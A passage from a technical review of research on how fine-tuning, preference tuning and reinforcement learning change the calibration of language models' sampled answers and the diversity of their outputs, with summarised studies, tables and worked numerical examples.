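new probability of t ∝ old probability of t × [1 + (e^τ − 1) g(t)]

where g(t) is the chance that the response will end up in the top class if the next token is t.

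Suppose a model gives Canberra a share of 0.7 and the share has to fall to 0.6, so e^τ is 0.643. If the first token is "Canberra", the response is certain to be in the top class, so g = 1 and the factor is 0.643. For "Sydney", g = 0 and the factor is 1. "It's" doesn't change the chance of a top-class response, so g is still 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. Rescaling divides all three factors by 0.75. The probability of "Canberra" falls by a seventh, that of "Sydney" rises by a third, and that of "It's" stays the same. If the response begins with "It's", the model makes the correction at the next token.

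(Lowering Canberra's share makes this particular answer worse. The correction pays because the model makes it on every question with a top share of 0.7, and on 40% of those the top answer is wrong.)

To apply the formula, the model must be able to estimate g(t) from the first token, which means estimating how likely it is to give each answer before it has written any of them. It doesn't need to identify the correct answer. The theorem on this step proves that a small circuit can compute the corrected probabilities from the original ones and g, but it doesn't prove that training finds such a circuit.

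Together, these steps suggest the testable conjecture that a base model's vote share will be calibrated on questions like those in its training text if the model can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. This is easy for "What is the capital of Australia?", but when a problem takes a page of algebra, a model usually can't tell what it will conclude until it has done the algebra.

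### Why the argument covers SFT but not training for reward

The equivalence between calibration and an irreducible loss depends on the loss. Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, each with two candidate answers. The leading answer is right on 60% of them and the other on 40%. If the model gives the leading answer a share of s, its average log loss is

−0.6 ln s − 0.4 ln(1 − s)

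which is lowest at s = 0.6. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

which is highest at s = 1. The same evidence that leads next-token training to a 60–40 split leads RLVR to unanimity. A KL penalty can stop the share short of 1, but where it stops depends on β. In RLHF and DPO the optimum likewise depends on β and on the annotators' preferences, as the 60–40 example in the previous section showed, so there is no reason for it to coincide with accuracy.

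SFT uses the log loss, so the argument applies to it, at least for questions that resemble the SFT examples. But calibration may also depend on when training stops. Image classifiers are often overconfident when base language models are not. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is because developers of classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on new data has started to rise, while developers of language models watch that loss and stop. If so, making many passes over a small SFT dataset could also harm calibration, even though the loss function hasn't changed.

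*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a parallel argument with a simpler correction, which scales the probability of every response above some probability threshold by the same factor. The slope of the loss under this correction measures the gap between the model's total probability for those responses and their frequency in the data. Pretraining should bring the slope close to zero, but post-training need not keep it there. This is a much weaker kind of calibration, and Kalai and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible string the same probability satisfies it perfectly.

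### Measurements on base and tuned models

To test the conjecture, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations, mostly on base and tuned versions of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets:

- GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, trivia questions
- SimpleQA, factual questions chosen because OpenAI's models of the time found them hard

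For each question, they put five solved examples in the prompt and drew 50 samples at temperature 1, using up to 10,000 questions per dataset. The prompts asked for one of three styles of answer: a word or short phrase, a complete sentence, or, for mathematics only, written-out reasoning followed by an answer (chain of thought). A script compared the mathematical answers, except those written as complete sentences. For all other responses, a tuned Qwen model extracted the core answer, and on the trivia and factual questions it also judged whether two answers meant the same.

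The error measure was a smoothed expected calibration error (ECE), which averages over neighbouring vote shares instead of sorting them into bins. With fifty samples, the most common answer's vote share still has a fairly small upward bias. If a model is evenly split between two answers, that share averages 0.56 instead of 0.5. Measured errors of a few hundredths could therefore come from the sampling.

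The results for base models match the theory well. When they answered in a phrase or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated on all four datasets, even those with under a billion parameters, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Small models are wrong more often, but their samples also disagree more often. Calibration was about as good for sentences as for phrases, even though the sentence prompts used examples with varied structures to draw out different wordings. This supports the claim that vote shares match accuracy for meanings, not just for particular strings.

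Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because their vote shares were too high. The errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 illustrate the contrast:

| Model and style of answer | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Tuned, phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
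| Tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Tuned, reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

For sentences, the error rises from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The errors for phrases are even larger, but hard to believe. An error of 0.94 requires the samples to agree almost unanimously on nearly every question, and the plurality answer to be right on at most about 6% of questions. The format of the responses may explain part of this error. Nakkiran and colleagues report that Qwen models in particular sometimes reasoned even when the prompt asked for a single word, and they excluded such responses only if the first line was longer than about 15 characters. If a tuned model opened its reasoning with a short label on a separate line, the response could pass this filter, and the label would count as a unanimous wrong answer.

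We also need care when comparing the calibration errors of tuned models that differ in ability. A model whose samples always agree has an error of one minus its accuracy, which is the largest error an overconfident model can have. A tuned model that is right 90% of the time can therefore have an overconfidence error of at most 0.1, even if its vote shares carry no information. Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between error and accuracy among the overconfident models beyond this limit.

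Most of the tuned models had gone through several stages of post-training, so the overall comparison can't show which stage harmed calibration. A comparison of the base model Mistral 7B with a version after SFT and a version after SFT and then DPO comes closer. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that SFT need not destroy calibration, but weaker evidence that DPO usually does, because it covers a single family of 7B models and the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new objective.

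In their November 2025 abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues blamed the loss of calibration on "RL instruction-tuning", but in the ICLR 2026 version they blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The broader wording fits the evidence better, since DPO isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense and most of the released models mix several methods. Other work also suggests that tuning worsens calibration. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) found lower ECE in base models than in their tuned versions in its main experiments, and *BaseCal* (2026) uses base models to correct the confidence of tuned ones.

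### Testing whether a model can predict its own answers

Comparing base and tuned models tests the proposed mechanism only indirectly, so Nakkiran and colleagues measured how well a base model can learn to predict its own answers. They sampled a base model 50 times on each GSM8K question and reduced each response to its final answer. They then trained the model to produce those answers directly from the question, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small number of added ones. The target was the model's own distribution of answers, right or wrong, so the test needs no answer key.

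This task is unusual when the original responses contain reasoning, because the adapted model must give the answers that the original model would reach after working through the problem, in the same proportions, but without reasoning first.

With q as the adapted model's distribution, the measure of failure on 2,000 held-out questions was

gap = (average of −ln q(b | x) over the original model's answers b) − (average semantic entropy of the original model)

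The gap equals the KL divergence of the original distribution from the prediction, so it is zero when the prediction is perfect. No predictor can bring the first term below the semantic entropy.

The experiment tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with each of the three answer styles, for a total of 15 cases. Cases with a small gap also had a small calibration error. Both were large only in the cases with written-out reasoning and when the 0.5B model answered in sentences.

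That last case is the most informative because it doesn't involve reasoning. Most of the correlation comes from the difference between reasoning and direct answers, which differ in many ways besides predictability, such as length. The 0.5B model didn't reason in its sentences, yet it was bad at predicting its own answers and badly calibrated. But this is only one case, and all 15 cases come from one family of models on one dataset.

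### When reasoning makes the vote too weak

The theory correctly predicts that reasoning breaks the calibration of base models on mathematics, but it doesn't predict the direction of the error. On both mathematics datasets, the base models became underconfident, with vote shares lower than their accuracy. On GSM8K, Nakkiran and colleagues report that the most common answer is almost always right but wins only a weak plurality.

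This is probably because samples now disagree for a different reason. If a model answers directly and lacks the relevant knowledge, all its samples lack it too, so voting can't help. If it reasons first, many errors are slips in arithmetic or logic that differ from one sample to the next. Suppose a model makes a slip in 30% of its samples on every problem, with a different wrong result each time. The correct answer gets a vote share of about 0.7, but it is almost always the plurality answer over 50 samples, so the calibration error is about 0.3. Wang and colleagues relied on this pattern when they proposed voting over lines of reasoning.

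Slips are also more likely in long texts, because a model continues from its own earlier mistakes. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured a related effect by comparing a model's entropy per token on text it generates with its log loss per token on text that people wrote. The two are equal for a model that matches human text. They tested base models with up to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, stories and code, with samples of up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy was well above the loss, and the gap grew as the text got longer. Larger models were hardly better on articles and stories, but moderately better on code.

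Instruction tuning lowered the entropy in these tests but raised log loss on human text, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. If the same happens in written-out mathematics, base models scatter their final answers more than their uncertainty justifies, and tuning reduces the scatter, eventually by too much. Cao and colleagues didn't measure votes or mathematical reasoning, so this link is a guess.

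The vote shares of tuned models partly fit it. With reasoning, tuned models were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. In the Qwen3 table, tuning lowers the calibration error for reasoning at all three sizes, for example from 0.230 to 0.099 at 4B. If these three models follow the general pattern for their dataset, their vote shares were 20 to 23 points below their accuracy before tuning and 10 to 15 points above it afterward.

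The earlier limit on how much extra agreement is justified applies only to models that start out calibrated. If a model's vote shares start 20 points below its accuracy, its agreement can rise 20 points with no gain in accuracy, and each point brings the vote shares closer to the accuracy. So before we call extra agreement overconfidence, we need to know how the base model's vote shares compared with its accuracy. On mathematics with reasoning, they were often too low.

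### What calibration leaves open

Calibrated vote shares may still separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. Before tuning, the model in the invented table was perfectly calibrated but had an AUROC of only 0.71. A perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy but vote shares of 0.95 and 0.25, instead of 0.8 and 0.4, would have an AUROC of 0.86. Among calibrated models, discrimination depends on how widely the vote shares vary, and the theory doesn't predict how widely they will. Nakkiran and colleagues report calibration errors but not AUROC, so their results don't show whether tuned models rank their answers worse than base models do.

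A model can also look calibrated across a dataset because its errors on different topics cancel. Answers with a vote share of 0.7 might be right 80% of the time on geography and 60% on sport. The theory predicts that a base model will be calibrated on each topic if it can easily tell the topics apart, because it could then learn a separate correction for each. Where it can't tell them apart, the errors will remain.

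The conjecture also requires that the questions resemble the training text and that the text gives the right answers. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same mistake, samples from a base model that matches their text will agree on that mistake. Agreement may therefore be a poor guide to the truth on TruthfulQA even before tuning, which matters for any comparison that uses the dataset, including Liu's measurements of the single-cluster rate.

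Another limit is that the evaluations all used temperature 1, where samples follow the model's learned probabilities. Lower temperatures raise agreement without changing the model, so a base model calibrated at temperature 1 will tend to be overconfident at the settings people often use for voting. In mathematical reasoning, where base models are underconfident at temperature 1, a lower temperature could instead improve calibration.

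A tuned model could still be calibrated, even though the theory's reason to expect calibration no longer applies after preference tuning or RLVR. The penalty β might happen to suit the strength of the evidence, or the concentration from tuning might cancel the scatter from long reasoning. This calibration would hold only on some tasks, as the tuned models' opposite errors on the two mathematics datasets suggest, so a developer would have to check it on each new type of question.

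## Measured drops in the diversity of samples

Researchers can measure how similar a tuned model's samples have become without an answer key, which they would need to check whether its vote shares match its accuracy. They have therefore measured similarity on many more tasks, including some with no right answer. Some measures compare wording, some compare content, and some compare only the final answers. Vote share depends only on the final answers, so it can stay the same while the wording becomes more uniform, or rise while the wording becomes more varied.

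### Fewer choices at each step after preference tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They measured diversity per input (among responses to the same prompt) and across inputs (among responses to different prompts). RLHF reduced both, although it generalised better than SFT to prompts unlike the training data. Only per-input diversity is relevant to agreement between samples. A model that opens every reply with the same phrase loses diversity across inputs, but its samples for any one question need not agree more. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) also found that RLHF reduced diversity in most of its tests.

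A comparison of RLHF with SFT doesn't show how far SFT had already moved a model from its base version. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base and tuned models directly. They estimated the branching factor, which is the effective number of next tokens a model chooses between at each step:

B = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the model's responses to a prompt, and N is their length in tokens. A model that chose evenly among three tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 3. If the three tokens instead had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at every step, it would be 2.45.

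There are far too many possible responses to compute H exactly, so Yang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1. For short responses, they averaged the entropy of the next-token distribution over all the steps. For long ones, they averaged −ln p over the tokens the model chose. This takes less computation, and the two averages converge as responses get longer.

In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, base models typically had a branching factor 2 to 5 times that of their tuned versions. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where tuning could cut the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. The sampling settings probably exaggerate the gap, because at each step Yang and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. If a tuned model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the second token is dropped and the branching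 factor for that step is 1 instead of 1.38.

Giving a base model a short opening in the style of a tuned model also lowered its branching factor. Yang and colleagues therefore suspect that tuning mostly steers a model toward predictable kinds of text it could already produce.

The branching factor reflects variation in both wording and content, so we can't convert it into a vote share. At a branching factor of 1.2, a five-token answer has about 2.5 effective versions, while a 100-token response has about 80 million, all of which could reach the same conclusion. The branching factor also tends to fall as a response goes on, even in base models. In written-out mathematics, samples can disagree even when the branching factor is low near the end, because by then each sample is continuing its own line of reasoning, which may leave only one plausible final answer in that sample and a different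 one in another.

### Tasks where samples should differ

Some prompts state how varied the samples should be, which makes it easier to judge whether a model's samples have become too similar. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to pick one option at random according to stated probabilities. For each target distribution, they drew 200 samples and measured the total variation distance between the samples and the target. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the distributions don't overlap. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, a model that always answers A is at a distance of 0.3.

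The distance, averaged over five targets, rose from 0.19 for the base Llama 3.1 8B to 0.34 for its tuned version, an increase of 0.15. The increases for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were 0.26 and 0.34. The base models were also unreliable samplers, and all three did badly on two targets with five unequal options. In one exception to the trend, tuned Llama matched a 70–30 target better than its base model did.

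The Qwen figures are the most extreme. When the target was an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5, the tuned model's distance from it was 0.80, the largest possible, so nearly every sample gave the same number. On the other four targets, its distances also matched those of a model that always gives one of the most probable options.

Jang and colleagues ran two checks on whether tuning itself causes this. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions of tokens of additional training but no instruction tuning, did slightly better at the task than the base model (a distance of 0.168 against 0.203). They also added the difference between a tuned model's weights and its base model's weights to the base model in increasing proportions, keeping the prompt fixed. In the two model families they tested, the distance grew as they added more. Together, these checks are stronger evidence than a comparison of two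 released models, because neither a changed prompt nor extra training in general can explain the results.

The Mistral result shows that preference tuning isn't the only possible cause, since the developers describe that model's post-training as SFT without RLHF. The result is consistent with the argument that SFT can preserve calibration, because that argument covers only questions like those in the SFT data, which probably contains few requests for random draws.

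Errors can't explain the loss of diversity here, because the task has no single right answer and varied output is correct. The information missing from the samples is also still in the model. In a related test, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52 when it sampled but only 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities in a single response. Jang and colleagues' sampling tests don't show whether factual uncertainty disappears from samples in the same way, because following an instruction to be random is different from being unsure of a fact.

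### Several answers in one response

Samples can also become more alike because each one says more. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on two sets of open-ended questions. One set had 434 short questions on contested topics, such as whether talent is inherited. On these, the average share of word stems that two responses had in common rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, and the average response grew from 37 words to 412.

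Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had dropped useful information. They used GPT-4 to judge how much of each base response a chat response covered and how helpful the base response was. The base responses with the most uncovered content tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated content already in the chat response. They conclude that tuning removes irrelevant text and combines into one response information that the base model spreads over several.

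They also sorted responses to the contested questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model shifted strongly toward "both", and its samples agreed with each other much more often. If we counted "both" as an answer in a vote, it would have a high share, but that would not be overconfidence, because each "both" response describes a disagreement.

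This explanation works less well for the questions on which people usually take votes among samples. A response about colds can list five remedies, but a response to "What is the capital of Australia?" normally has to name one city. The surrounding text could still express doubt, but a program that extracts only the city would discard that text.

### Losses at each stage of training

OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are open model families whose developers publish the versions saved between training stages. Jang and colleagues found that OLMo 2's distance from the stated distributions grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO each added about 0.09, and RLVR added about 0.03.

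Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics and code to stories and contested opinions. They drew 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6 and removed any reasoning before comparing the responses. For their main measure of diversity in content, they converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaged the distance between pairs. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

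| OLMo 3 version | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |

The Think and Instruct versions went through the same three training stages and ended with similar diversity, but lost it at different points. Think lost most of its diversity during SFT, which used data from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The developers made Instruct by taking Think after its SFT stage and training it further on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the lost diversity. DPO then removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, although retraining a model that had already lost diversity may also have contributed.

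This fits the view that SFT has no built-in tendency to concentrate outputs, since a model that imitates narrow examples will produce narrow responses. It also means that DPO's effect in one pipeline may be a poor guide to its effect in another, because the effect depends on how much diversity is left when DPO begins.

Six other versions, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept 93% of its diversity on average. This is weak evidence that RLVR preserves diversity, because the training changed the models little. On GSM8K, they scored between about 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

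After tuning, samples can vary more in wording but less in meaning. On story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the distance in meaning between samples fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only distinct word sequences would have concluded that tuning made the stories more varied.

Two solutions that differ only in the final number can be close in meaning by the first measure, even though they are votes for different answers. Karouzos and colleagues also ran Think with its reasoning switched off. On GSM8K, the distance in meaning didn't change, although accuracy fell by 18%. A different measure, which uses a classifier to judge whether one response implies or contradicts another, rose from 0.70 to 0.87. Karouzos and colleagues think the model was now giving varied wrong answers.

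### Pass@k before and after RLVR

Many researchers have studied diversity in mathematics and code through pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR with k up to the hundreds or more. The RLVR models were better at k = 1, but as k grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32B base model led its RLVR version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

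Two invented questions show how the curves can cross. RLVR makes the model much better at question A, which it already solved fairly often, and worse at question B, which it almost never solved.

| | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving A in one sample | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance of solving B in one sample | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| **Average pass@1** | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| **Average pass@10** | 0.49 | 0.50 |
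| **Average pass@256** | 0.96 | 0.61 |

Yue and colleagues found signs of this pattern in accuracy on individual Minerva problems. After RLVR, a 7B Qwen model solved more of the problems almost every time, but there were also more that it never solved. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 gradually fell.

Some of the base models' success at large k could come from lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning. They also found similar curves on programming tasks, where guessing is nearly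 useless because a program has to pass a set of tests.

When Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. This suggests that RLVR does more than the equivalent of lowering the temperature. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. In theory, such a penalty favours diversity among equally accurate models, so this result suggests that the theoretical optimum is a poor guide to what short, imperfect training runs produce.

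A drop in pass@k at large k is weak evidence about the results of voting. In the invented example, the correct answer to question B makes up 1% of samples before training and 0.1% afterward, so it would almost certainly lose the vote both times.

### The dispute over diversity collapse

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested earlier reports that training for reasoning raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k. They compared three models trained with reinforcement learning against the model they all started from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, at k = 1, 5 and 10. They found no consistent collapse and reported that when pass@k fell, pass@1 usually fell too.

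Their figures don't fully support that last claim. On AIME 2024, II-Thought gained 2.5 points at k = 1 but lost 3.6 at k = 10. On the 2023 AMC, another competition, DeepScaleR gained 6.1 points at k = 1 but lost 1.7 at k = 10. The third model, Open-RS3, had no significant accuracy gains, so it is a poor test of whether such gains reduce diversity. For the other two, the advantage over the starting model was smaller at k = 10 than at k = 1 in five of six comparisons. The advantage would shrink if the curves were about to cross, but also if both models were approaching the same ceiling. The tests have only 30 or 40 questions, so one question is worth 2.5 to 3.3 points and the small losses could be noise.

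One possible reason for the disagreement with Yue and colleagues is the range of k. In the invented example, the two models score almost the same at k = 10 but very differently at k = 256. Another possible reason is the starting checkpoint. Yue and colleagues began their mathematics experiments with base models, while Hochlehnert and colleagues used a model that had already been through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. If that stage removed much of the diversity, as the SFT stage did in OLMo 3 Think, reinforcement learning would have had less left to remove.

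Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, provide evidence on which reason matters more, because their main comparison starts from the same 1.5B DeepSeek model but uses far more samples. They drew between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per question, depending on the task, and counted a question as solved if at least one sample was correct. After long reinforcement learning, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model had missed, but missed 175 that the starting model had solved. Random variation between two equally capable models would produce about as many gains as losses, so the drop in the share of questions solved, from about 75% to 72%, is real, although small.

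Starting from a distilled model therefore doesn't prevent the loss, and the range of k is the better explanation. Training length also matters. In another run on a 1.5B DeepSeek model, Wu and colleagues found that pass@256 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 88.0% to 86.7% after 30 training steps and to 79.7% after 300. Such a change could easily go unnoticed in a short run tested with ten samples.

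Wu and colleagues also trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same dataset with either SFT or an RLVR method called DAPO. SFT kept or raised pass@256 on all six benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher than SFT at k = 1 (40.8% against 36.0%) but lower at k = 256 (55.2% against 66.9%). SFT on a stronger model's solutions can thus extend the range of problems a model solves, even though SFT can also make responses much more alike, as in the OLMo 3 results. Pass@k and distance in meaning measure different kinds of diversity, so one can fall without the other falling.

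### Uncertain steps and concentrated answers

Wu and colleagues used answer entropy, which comes closer to measuring agreement. They drew 32 responses per mathematics question, extracted the final answers, and applied the semantic entropy formula to the share of responses that gave each distinct answer. They also measured token entropy, the average uncertainty over the next token.

Answer entropy fell in every comparison between a model and its RLVR version. Token entropy moved in both directions:

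| Model trained with RLVR | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

Token entropy and answer entropy both fell in two AceReason models and a 7B Skywork model. The Skywork model had lower token entropy than the 7B AceReason model but higher answer entropy, so the ranking of models can depend on the measure.

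A model can become less predictable at each step and still reach the same answer more often, because different methods can lead to the same answer. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) trained a 14B Qwen base model with DAPO and found that entropy rose most at tokens where the base model was already uncertain and barely changed elsewhere. If those tokens are points where a solution can take several directions, RLVR may be making a model's methods more varied and its answers more consistent. An earlier study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, likewise found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect token-level diversity and the diversity of whole outputs differently.

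Token entropy and the branching factor are therefore unreliable substitutes for agreement between answers. Answer entropy is much closer to vote share, but Wu and colleagues counted all unfinished responses as one extra answer, so their answer entropy can change just because training makes a model finish more of its responses.

### Fewer errors or less information

In mathematics, accuracy rises as answers concentrate, so some of the diversity is lost because there are fewer wrong answers. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance in meaning among all 16 responses and again among only the correct ones. If the distance falls as much among correct responses as among all responses, the removal of errors can't explain the loss. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained among the correct responses. The share was 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions,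 and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

This division doesn't suit voting, however. Variety among correct responses to a mathematics problem doesn't affect the vote, and Karouzos and colleagues count the rest of the loss in diversity as quality control, though it can include wrong answers that have converged. Suppose 11 of 16 samples give 11 different wrong answers before tuning and the same wrong answer afterward. Diversity falls among all the responses but not among the correct ones, so the method classifies the loss as quality control even though all 11 answers are still wrong.

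The figures from Wu and colleagues also don't show whether the remaining errors became more concentrated. ProRL's error rate fell by 24% and its answer entropy by 49%, but entropy can fall faster than the error rate without any change in the errors that remain. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to half the questions and is right 60% of the time on the other half, with scattered errors. If training makes it right every time on the second half, the error rate falls by 29%, from 70% to 50%, and answer entropy falls to zero, even though the answers to the first half haven't changed.

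*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports answer entropy over 256 samples for two small Qwen models before and after RLVR. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model had almost never solved. According to the paper, this suggests that RLVR often makes a model settle on a wrong answer on hard questions. This is the most direct evidence here that wrong answers gain agreement too. But the results are averages, and the trained model may have learned to solve some of these questions.

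Even if wrong answers gain agreement, right answers may gain more, as in one column of the invented table of ten questions. A measure of diversity averaged over questions can't show this, because it doesn't separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong.

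## Whether agreement still flags errors after preference tuning

For several years, researchers studied how tuning affects the link between confidence and correctness using the probability a model assigns to its answer, rather than agreement between samples. Measuring this probability takes one run of the model instead of many samples.

### Evidence from answer probabilities

The best-known example is a pair of calibration plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). They compare the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely in the base version and much less closely after post-training. OpenAI hasn't released the weights of either version, so later studies used open models.

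Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained a 7B Llama model with SFT and then RLHF. For SFT they used either Alpaca, which was written by a GPT model, or OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. They measured calibration on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia, and the answer letters in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. SFT usually worsened calibration, especially with Alpaca, and almost every extra pass over the data worsened it further. This fits the earlier suggestion about repeated passes over a small SFT dataset.

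RLHF did no significant further harm to calibration, but this is weak evidence that preference tuning is harmless, because RLHF started from a model that SFT on Alpaca had already made badly calibrated. It also used LoRA, which limited the damage from SFT in the same experiments.

More recent comparisons also find overconfidence after tuning. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports it on MMLU for several open models, regardless of the dataset used to tune them. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Their measure of confidence was the probability of the answer letter on MMLU. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised ECE by 13.1 points,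 from 0.062 to 0.193. Putting the questions in the chat format that tuned models normally use added another 2.7 points. In that format, the tuned Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time with an ECE of 0.42, about the same as a model that is certain of every answer. (The paper describes the ECE as covering all four options. A model that was always certain would then score only about 0.21 at this accuracy, so the figures appear to cover only the chosen answer.)

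### Why a token probability is not a vote share

If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and gives C a probability of 0.7, about 70% of its samples at temperature 1 will be C, so the two kinds of confidence match. If the model reasons before answering, the two can differ widely, because each sample may give its own final letter a probability near 1 even when the samples are split between B and C.

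They also differ when the answer is free text. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, point out that the probability of one string leaves out every other string that gives the same answer. In the Australian example, the string "Canberra" was three of the ten samples, but the answer Canberra had a vote share of 0.6. Sampling settings such as temperature also change how often an answer appears, but not the probability the model originally gave it.

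The choice of confidence measure can greatly affect calibration. Cole and colleagues tested Google's PaLM on TriviaQA, using ten samples per question at temperature 0.5. The ECE was 0.205 for the probability of the answer, but only 0.052 for the share of samples that matched PaLM's answer at temperature zero. The AUROCs were much closer, at 0.826 and 0.844. We therefore can't judge how well calibrated a tuned model's vote shares are from its overconfident token probabilities.

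Even for measures that need only one run, tuning does less consistent harm on free-text questions. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, in base and tuned versions, without repeated sampling. On multiple-choice questions, tuning worsened calibration by many of their measures. On general-knowledge questions without listed options, some measures improved after tuning.

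### Ten samples per question on TruthfulQA

Liu did measure repeated samples, drawing ten answers of up to 40 tokens from a tuned Qwen3-14B at temperature 1 for each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA. Liu grouped the answers by shared letter pairs, using the 0.4 threshold mentioned earlier. If one answer resembled a second and the second resembled a third, all three counted as the same, even if the first and third did not resemble each other.

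To compare stages of training, Liu used the first 200 questions and three model families with public base versions:

| Model | Single-cluster rate | Mean number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
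| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT (Tulu 3) | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT, DPO and RLVR (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

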